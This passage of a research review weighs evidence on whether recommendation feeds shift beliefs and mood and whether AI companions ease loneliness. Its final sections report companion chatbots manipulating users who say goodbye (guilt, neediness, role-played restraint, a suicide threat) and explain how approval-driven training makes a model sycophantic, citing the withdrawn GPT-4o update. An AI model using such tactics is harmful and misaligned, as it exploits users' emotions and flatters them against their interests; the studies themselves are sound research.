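Sceptics also point to history. Mansfield and colleagues list waves of concern about television, video games and online games, and warn that fears about social media may end up looking like those about radio dramas, comics and Dungeons & Dragons. *Like this meta-analysis* (Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison with video games. The American Academy of Pediatrics also had to revise its advice of no screens before the age of two and at most two hours a day afterwards, which it rewrote in 2016 after a review found too little evidence for specific limits.

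If people have often mistaken novelty for danger, it makes sense to ask for good evidence before believing the next alarm. Rausch replied in Fortune that this time "really is different". He has a point, at least about the technology, because a comic book could not adapt to what kept a particular child reading, as a feed can. The history is a reason to be cautious about the critics' claims, but researchers still need to measure what feeds do.

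Alex Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, extends the argument to chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. She says legislators are repeating an approach that didn't work for social media. She rejects comparisons with tobacco because every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ. She also thinks "sycophancy" is too vague to regulate, since what one user considers flattery another considers politeness, and notes that people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice.

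That last point is a strange one for a sceptic to rely on, because it supports the critics' complaint about engagement. Ambrose also concedes that unhealthy relationships with chatbots played a part in some children's suicides, and she objects to companions that become "sad" when a user fails to log in. But she disputes that such cases justify treating every chatbot as dangerous.

### The cost of a false alarm

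Odgers worries most that blaming social media might distract from the real causes of young people's distress. Mansfield and colleagues suggest that pandemics, social inequality and environmental crises may affect both mental health and technology use. A government that restricts an app and considers the matter settled would leave all of these problems in place. However, Odgers does not show that attention has been diverted in this way, and a country can both regulate feeds and hire school counsellors.

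A ban could also deprive young people of support, which is a more concrete concern. Mansfield and colleagues cite smaller studies in which social media improved well-being in LGBT communities and helped Black teenagers develop a positive identity. They add that large surveys rarely collect enough detail to test for such benefits, so an average can hide them as easily as it hides harm. Ambrose makes a similar case for chatbots, citing a finding that one in eight American adolescents uses them for mental-health advice and noting that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. A ban would take away a source of advice that is available at three in the morning, when a friend or therapist may not be. But availability does not show that chatbots help, and Ambrose says the effects of AI companions remain under-researched.

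## The view that AI companions relieve isolation

Other researchers think chatbots help, at least when people have little other company. Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, has run some of the best-known experiments. He got the idea in 2022 while writing a teaching case about Replika, whose chief executive and investors told him that people used the app because they were lonely, and that it worked. He then built a chatbot and talked to it for 15 minutes a day, which, he told the Stanford Social Innovation Review, "would actually make us feel better".

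The argument is mostly about access. Good one-to-one conversation relieves loneliness, but someone has to be available for it. A companion app's basic version is usually free, and it answers at any hour and reaches people who live far from others or can't easily leave home.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested whether such apps relieve loneliness, as their makers say, in the working paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. The Journal of Consumer Research published a revised version under the same title in 2026, but the figures below come from the working paper.

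### What users write in reviews

The researchers trained a language model to find mentions of loneliness in about 47,000 App Store reviews of ChatGPT and five companion apps. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 for the rest.

Some people use these apps because they are lonely, and many of them like the result, but the reviews can't show that the apps made anyone less lonely. As the researchers acknowledge, lonely people may give higher ratings, and users who felt worse may have deleted the app without reviewing it.

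The working paper also examined 3,201 conversations on Cleverbot, an older companion app. About 5% contained an explicit statement of loneliness, such as "I've never had a friend before I met you." These conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the others. A company that tunes its app for engagement would therefore find lonely users especially valuable, whether or not the app helps them.

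### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In April 2023 the researchers recruited 601 people online for a randomised experiment. Some chatted by text for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-3. Others chatted with another participant, used YouTube or did nothing. A fifth group chatted with Jessie after the researchers had told them it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

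| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The groups are small because the researchers excluded about half the sample for failing a comprehension question that seems to have confused people. The results held when they included those participants. They also excluded most of the fifth group, because those participants saw through the deception.

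According to the journal abstract, AI companions relieve loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person", and more than YouTube does. The means and test statistics in the working paper imply that the chatbot beat doing nothing by 11.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, which is a clear difference. It beat YouTube by only 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so chance could explain the gap. The chatbot and the human partner came out almost level, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 7 points in the person's favour to 6 points in the chatbot's, so an experiment this size could easily have missed a large difference. The human partner was also a stranger from the same recruitment site rather than a friend.

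De Freitas made the effects sound larger in *Can AI make us less lonely?*, an essay in the newspaper To Vima, where he described drops of 20 "percentage points" for the chatbot and 19 for a person. Those figures are relative declines, and on the 100-point scale both drops were about 7 points.

### A week of daily chats

For the next experiment, the researchers moved Jessie to GPT-4 and added a memory of earlier conversations. The 314 people who finished seven days of 15-minute chats averaged 36.6 on the loneliness scale before a session and 30.7 after it, a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations. A comparison group of 362 people answered the loneliness questions each day without chatting, and the chatbot users' scores after a session were significantly lower than theirs on four of the seven days.

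Each session brought relief, but the relief didn't build up from one session to the next. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among the chatbot users. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

Asking people about their loneliness both before and after they use a friendly chatbot may also hint at the expected answer. In another experiment, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after they had used a chatbot. Loneliness scores were 25.6 for those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 for those who had used a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. This makes it unlikely that asking beforehand produced the effect, though participants could still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

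### Feeling heard

To find out which traits mattered, the researchers gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4: the caring companion, a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses, or the limited chatbot. Participants then rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to understand them and respond with empathy, and how well it performed at things like keeping track of the conversation.

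| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Feeling heard (0–100) | Performance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 8.7 | 71 | 82 |
| Formal assistant | 2.1 | 25 | 69 |
| Limited chatbot | −0.5 | 12 | 51 |

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies the difference in how heard users felt with each of two chatbots by the extra relief that goes with each point of feeling heard. For the companion and the assistant, this comes to 46 × 0.13 ≈ 6 points, nearly all of the 6.6-point gap in relief between them, and performance explained less of that gap.

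The experiment provides good evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a cold one. The evidence that it does so by making people feel heard is weaker, because the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not whether they felt heard. People whose mood had lifted for another reason might also have rated Jessie as a better listener. Unlike the cold chatbot, the companion also had a human name, and its messages didn't carry the label "Message generated by AI system". The journal version adds a check showing that distraction and talking about oneself don't explain the effect on their own. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, the chatbot also relieved loneliness more than writing in a journal.

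### Students who credited Replika with saving their lives

The most dramatic claims of benefit come from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), in which Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They recruited the students by email from a list of the app's users in late 2021 and gave each a $20 gift card. On a standard questionnaire, 90% scored as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely.

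Thirty of the Replika users in the sample, or 3%, wrote without being asked that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said it had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". In the whole sample, 63% described at least one benefit, most often having a friend or companion. Outside the group of thirty, 23% said Replika had encouraged contact with other people and 8% said it had replaced such contact, but most didn't mention either.

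These accounts deserve to be taken seriously as reports of what people experienced. The 3% figure may even be too low for this sample, since nobody asked directly about suicide. But without a control group, there is no way to know how many of the thirty would have survived anyway, perhaps by turning to a friend or a helpline. Replika at the time also referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain words, and those referrals may have helped some of them. The survey could also reach only people who were alive and had kept using the app for a month. It can support the claim that some users believe a companion saved them, but not provide a rate of lives saved to compare with any deaths.

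### Robots for older New Yorkers

Older people who live alone are perhaps the clearest example of people with little other company. In May 2022 New York State announced that it would give more than 800 of them an ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics. ElliQ starts conversations, suggests activities, gives reminders and places video calls. One recipient, who had lost her husband of 65 years, told Fortune (2023) that "with her here, I have somebody to talk to". When she fell, the robot called her neighbour and then her daughter.

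The company says that 95% of the programme's participants reported decreased loneliness, and UTMB (2026) repeats this wording. The figure counts people who felt only slightly less lonely as well as those who were no longer lonely at all. The director of the state's Office for the Aging, however, told WAMC (2023) that the programme had brought a 95% reduction in loneliness, which sounds as if loneliness had almost vanished.

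*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include company staff, traces the New York figure to 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. It also reports a survey across several programmes. Of the 278 users approached, 173 answered, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Even if no one who didn't answer had benefited, that would still be about half of everyone approached.

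But the robot itself presented the survey, and people may not like to tell a companion that it hasn't helped. Respondents had also used ElliQ on more days than non-respondents. The robot can place video calls, and 56% said it helped them connect with others, so some of the relief may have come from relatives rather than the AI. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials. In October 2026, researchers at UTMB, a Texas medical university, were recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with an ElliQ for about eight weeks.

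### Attachment and caregiving

De Freitas does not think the benefits make companions safe. His 2026 paper tries to explain the comfort and the danger together, using attachment theory, which psychologists developed to describe the bond between infants and their carers. He identifies four signs of attachment in people who use companions:

- **Proximity maintenance:** they keep the companion close, for example by leaving the app open while they work.
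- **Separation distress:** they grieve when it changes or disappears, as many Replika users did when the company removed erotic role play.
- **Safe haven:** they turn to it for comfort.
- **Secure base:** its support gives them the confidence to do things elsewhere, such as meet people.

He considers the evidence for the last of these the most tentative, though it matters most to the claim that companions reduce isolation. That evidence includes a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university.

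De Freitas calls companions "hyper" attachment targets because they combine features that other targets have only in part. A friend can respond with empathy but isn't always available and may judge, while a pet is available and doesn't judge but can't discuss its owner's problems. A companion seems to offer empathy, constant availability and conversation without judgment. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. Companions therefore seem to produce much more attachment than ordinary software, but "hyper" may be too strong if it means a bond stronger than any other.

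The more original part of the proposal is that companions can appeal to people's desire to comfort others who seem distressed, as well as their desire to be comforted. When a companion says it is lonely or hurt, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that appears to need help. De Freitas cites an audit in which all five companion apps examined used emotional appeals when people tried to leave. Bereaved older people are among those companions might help most, but he suggests they may also be particularly vulnerable because they have fewer others to look after.

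The caregiving explanation leads to two predictions. First, as users become more attached, a companion's displays of distress should become more effective at keeping them. Second, if companions replace human contact, feelings of responsibility and guilt towards the AI should explain part of that replacement, even after researchers account for the comfort it provides. If the second prediction fails, caregiving would be a poor explanation, though companions might still replace human contact. If both hold, designers could remove the simulated neediness and keep the empathy.

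### Compared with what?

Temporary relief from loneliness can still be worth having. But loneliness also prompts people to look for company, so a chatbot that eases it without leading to human contact could leave a person less lonely but more isolated. Stefano Puntoni, one of De Freitas's co-authors, raised this possibility with Knowledge at Wharton, asking whether people might stop seeking others because they are so comfortable with AI. An experiment that measures loneliness straight after a chat can't detect this effect. Longer trials have had mixed results. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students gained no more from two weeks with a chatbot than from a one-sentence journal, while *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes severely lonely Chinese students who were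 still benefiting after five months.

Defenders of AI companions can reply that even if a chatbot is worse than a friend, it may still be better than an evening alone. The 15-minute experiment supports this, since people who did nothing became lonelier. However, De Freitas and colleagues recruited ordinary online participants, not people who had nobody to talk to. According to Sasin's summary, lonelier participants benefited more, which is encouraging, but people with unusually high loneliness scores tend to score lower when retested, whatever happens in between.

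The alternative to an AI companion also depends on who is choosing. A housebound person with no visitors may have only the chatbot, while a first-year student is surrounded by other students who would also like to meet someone. A public agency can sometimes supply human company. In a four-week programme cited by De Freitas and colleagues, trained callers telephoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and reduced their loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues argue that such programmes are harder to expand than an app because they need staff. An agency that can pay for either callers or robots therefore has reason to compare their costs and benefits directly, and shouldn't judge the robots only against having no company.

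## Do recommendation feeds change what people believe, want and feel?

To find out whether feeds influence their users, researchers have audited what feeds select, altered the feeds of thousands of volunteers, and paid people to give up Facebook or Instagram. Nearly all the participants were American adults, and much of the work took place near an election, so researchers know far more about political attitudes than about tastes or friendships.

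### What engagement ranking amplifies

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's feed with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. The chronological set provides a baseline, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in almost any feed.

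Tweets in the engagement-based set expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers said these tweets made them feel angrier (0.27 SD) and worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD), though also a little happier (0.12 SD). These standard deviations measure the spread among tweets, not people. The results show that the feed's contents were angrier, but not whether readers were still angrier a week later.

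Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They slightly preferred tweets from the engagement-based feed overall (0.06 SD), but they valued its political tweets less than those from the chronological feed (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement-based feed kept people on the site longer. Kleinberg and colleagues had warned that longer use may not mean people are getting what they want. The audit supports that warning for political tweets, but gives it little support for Twitter as a whole.

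The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them, so people may be less partisan when choosing from a wider selection.

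X's ranking also changed which posts users saw. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in the chronological and algorithmic feeds in 2023. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed had larger shares of posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). It also had slightly larger shares of conservative posts (17%, compared with 15%) and liberal posts (33%, compared with 32%).

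Outsiders can't be sure how Twitter or X ranked posts at the time of a study. William Brady's team avoided this problem by building its own engagement-based feed for Bluesky, a smaller social network. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to that feed or one of two others for eight weeks (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*). According to Northwestern University (2026), where Brady teaches, the engagement-based feed amplified moralised, emotional and toxic political content. The critics' claim about exposure therefore has good support for political posts on text-based networks. It may not apply to TikTok or Instagram, where people mostly watch videos and look at pictures.

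### Experiments on political beliefs

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on a set of experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet over three months the researchers found no significant change in political attitudes or in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Other experiments in the project removed political ads, or reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that these also found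 no effect on polarisation.

Three later experiments complicate these results, which favoured the sceptics. In the first, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for seven weeks. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the trial tested turning the algorithm on as well as off.

Turning the recommendation feed on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, they became 7 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning it off changed views by only 0.02 SD, with a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal of the same size. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though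 the sample was too small to be sure.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a more selective change to the feed. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or undemocratic attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. A browser extension then reordered the X feeds of Democrats and Republicans for a week in the summer of 2024. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved the hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it added more hostile posts.

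Participants rated the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. If the ratings had an SD of around 20 degrees, both effects would be a little over 0.1 SD. Three in four participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

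Stray and colleagues ran a longer trial, using a browser extension to reorder the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five rankings, most of which favoured posts likely to reduce division. Together, the five rankings lowered affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

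| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | Consenting users, three months | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | 1,206 people, seven weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative; polarisation unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | 3,759 people, seven weeks | No significant change |
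| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts (X) | 727 people, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts (X) | 529 people, one week | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings (Facebook, Reddit, X) | 9,386 people, up to six months | 0.03 SD less polarised |

### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain why turning the algorithm on had an effect and turning it off did not. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. Someone who later turns the algorithm off will still see posts from the accounts they found through it. On this view, the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram came too late to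 detect the algorithm's effect, because participants went on reading accounts that years of algorithmic feeds had helped them choose.

This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because no one in the trial had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The people who didn't change their minds when it was turned off were a separate group who had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, and they may be harder to influence. The researchers still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other traits, but they acknowledge that something they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could explain it. Also, only a net 4 people in 100 began following a conservative account, which seems too few to sustain the whole shift in opinion, unless people who already followed such accounts added many more.

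The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Switching to a chronological feed alters many features at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of one kind of post and left other posts in place. This may be why their experiment shifted affective polarisation while those by Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues did not.

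The amount of politics in the feed probably matters too. About 6% of what Americans viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political, compared with 32% of the posts that participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw on X. The two figures define political content differently, and Piccardi's team excluded people who saw very little politics, but the gap is large. An effect on heavy readers of political posts could easily disappear in an average over all Facebook users.

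It's less clear how long the effects last. Piccardi and colleagues didn't follow people beyond the day after the experiment. The trial by Stray and colleagues shows that a small effect can continue for months while the new ranking stays in place, but not what happens after the ranking ends. They describe their result, a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, as similar to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees. But part of that fall came from people cooling towards their own party, so they warmed to the other one by less than 1.5 degrees.

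Feeds can therefore change political attitudes, at least on X, though the average changes so far are around a tenth of a standard deviation or less. The experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether the posts informed people or exploited their weaknesses, so they don't establish whether the feeds manipulated people.

### Mood while scrolling, and after quitting

Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys among the posts. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad while scrolling than their comparison group. Extra hostile posts raised both emotions by similar amounts. But the researchers detected neither change when they asked about emotions after the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being after seven weeks, and Stray and colleagues found none in their six-month trial.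 The order of posts seems to affect how people feel as they read, but there is little sign that the effect lasts after they stop scrolling.

Giving up a platform is a bigger change than reordering its feed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest deactivation experiments, which were part of the same 2020 project with Meta. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before the election, while the rest could earn $25 by staying off it for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the previous four weeks.

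Quitting Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (SD), and quitting Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test. Effects of this size equal about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A review of 419 trials found that psychological programmes such as therapy and mindfulness improved well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, more than four times the benefit of quitting Facebook.

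Seven earlier experiments had found a larger average benefit, 0.11 SD. Their individual results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, and both extremes came from trials with only about 150 people. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), which reported one of the seven, had suggested that people with worse mood at the start gained more from leaving Facebook. The much larger 2020 experiments found no significant difference of that kind. This weakens the idea that a small average hides serious harm to people who were already unhappy, though it doesn't rule out harm to some other group. In unplanned comparisons, the benefit of quitting Facebook was concentrated among people over 35, and the benefit of quitting Instagram was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 SD.

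Participants mostly shifted their time to other apps. Phone records from about a quarter of them show that quitting Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9 minutes. Quitting Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. If TikTok and YouTube affect mood in the same way, these experiments understate the benefit of leaving every feed. They are also a poor test of whether feeds displace time with friends, since people who gained no time away from their phones had no extra time to see friends. The mood score also didn't include loneliness.

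Other reasons for caution are that fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, that participants had to be willing to quit for $25 a week, and that their friends stayed on the platform. Even so, the experiments provide much better evidence than the surveys that critics and sceptics have argued over. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own data, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the opposite sign to the experimental result.

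### Whether feeds change what people want

None of these experiments measured whether a feed had changed its users' tastes. The evidence that a recommender could benefit from changing them still comes from theory and simulation, such as Carroll and colleagues' work with simulated users. The new follows on X come closest to field evidence, but they are ambiguous because a person who starts following a conservative activist may have acquired a new taste or may have discovered someone they would always have liked.

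Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over the years the algorithm also shapes the chronological feed that researchers use as a baseline. A chronological feed therefore can't show what people wanted before ranking influenced them.

Platforms hold much of the missing data, including which posts a feed evaluated but didn't show, how it scored them, what people did on their phones, and whom each user followed from the first day. Without this access, Piccardi and colleagues had to take the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues relied largely on participants' own reports that they had stayed on their assigned feed. Platforms also have the results of their own tests, but companies run many of these to learn what keeps people coming back and may not measure what users come to want.

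An experiment that could settle the matter would begin when people open an account, before any ranking has influenced whom they follow:

1. The platform randomly assigns new users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one based on what they say they value.
2. At the start and throughout the next year, all of them rate the same varied set of posts.
3. Everyone then moves to a chronological feed for three months. The platform clears the list of followed accounts for a random half of each group and asks those users to choose again.
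4. Researchers compare what the groups choose and how they rate the posts.

If people from the engagement-based feed still wanted different things after starting again with an empty list of followed accounts, the feed would have changed their tastes. If differences remained only among those who had kept their lists, the accounts they followed would be sustaining the effect. If the groups became alike again, the influence would have lasted only while people used the feed. The same trial could measure loneliness and time spent with friends.

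Each group needs about 2 × (2.8/d)² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 6,300 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 38,000 in total. Academics would struggle to recruit and keep that many for fifteen months, but a large platform could do it easily. One way to protect such a study's independence is to follow the 2020 project, in which the academics had the final say over the analysis and text and Meta could not block publication.

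Even this trial would not measure some of the effects of feeds. Stray and colleagues note that changing the ranking for every user would also change what people's friends share and what journalists, politicians and other creators decide to post. To measure that, a platform would have to change the feed for whole cities or countries and compare them with places where the feed stayed the same.

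## Do chatbots manipulate the people who talk to them?

A feed influences people through other people's posts, and the experiments on feeds couldn't show whether those posts informed readers or exploited them. Chatbots are easier to study in this respect because the software writes the words itself. Researchers can read them, change a single reply and see what people do next. Most of this research is about chatbots that discourage users from leaving, flatter them, or argue about politics.

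### How companions respond to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a companion chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot and about 12% of those on Flourish, a wellness companion. The share passed 50% in long conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and a company that sells advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases has a reason to keep the user talking.

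The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps, 1,200 in all. GPT-4o played the user in place of real people, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read every reply and decided whether it was manipulative.

Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. The paper's abstract gives 43% for all six apps, but the counts for the individual apps don't produce that number with or without Flourish. Among the five, the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika and 57% on Talkie. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called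 the overall figure "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion like the one in their loneliness experiments, and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

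| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral reply) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
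| Hint of something to come | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The widely reported 14-fold rise in messages comes from the hint of something to come, which raised the average from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is so large because people rarely wrote back after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, people who got the hint sent about three more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer. That takes little time from one person's evening, but it could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night.

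Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty or keen to continue they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity accounted for part of the extra time and messages after the hint. Anger was linked to more messages and more words but not to more time, presumably because people stayed just long enough to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. As in the loneliness experiments, the researchers randomised the replies and not the feelings, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work. But a follow-up with 1,160 people supports the analysis. After a 15-minute chat, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 among those who got the hint and 52 among those who didn't, while expected enjoyment was almost the same (57 and 58). The hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

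Politeness may also keep people talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered courteously. One person, whose chatbot companion had just role-played grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

The participants had only just met Jessie, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so it is not surprising that neediness kept them talking for the least time. De Freitas has predicted that a companion's displays of distress will work better on people who are attached to it, but this experiment couldn't test that. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Their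 companions coaxed them to go on talking, professed to need care and begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online, so the study can't show how often this happens. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces the basic technique of acting needy back to the Tamagotchi, a toy pet of the 1990s that needed constant attention from its owner.

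De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether companies asked for these replies or the models picked them up in training. The researchers chose popular characters at random on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, and some may be possessive because their creators wanted drama. That can't explain the 31% on Replika, which offers each user a single companion.

Competition might discourage the cruder tactics, since people said they would leave an app that tried to restrain them or pleaded with them. It would do less to discourage hints of something to come, which kept people in the conversation longest without making them more inclined to quit the app, even though they rated these hints as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation, cites other evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report being influenced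 by it.

### How approval teaches a model to flatter

Companion apps have a commercial motive to delay a goodbye. Sycophancy can arise without one, because training makes highly rated replies more likely and people tend to rate agreement highly. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles, and the model could give either of two replies. The frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. The flattering reply scores only 0.5 for quality but has a 90% chance of a thumbs-up. (The numbers are invented.) The result depends on how much each signal counts:

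- **Quality counts for 80% and approval for 20%:** the frank reply wins, by 0.74 to 0.58.
- **Each counts for half:** the flattering reply wins, by 0.70 to 0.65.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fits this pattern, and the company's checks before launch also gave too much weight to approval. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the model did well on the general tests of behaviour. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call". Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because they may like it for being sycophantic.

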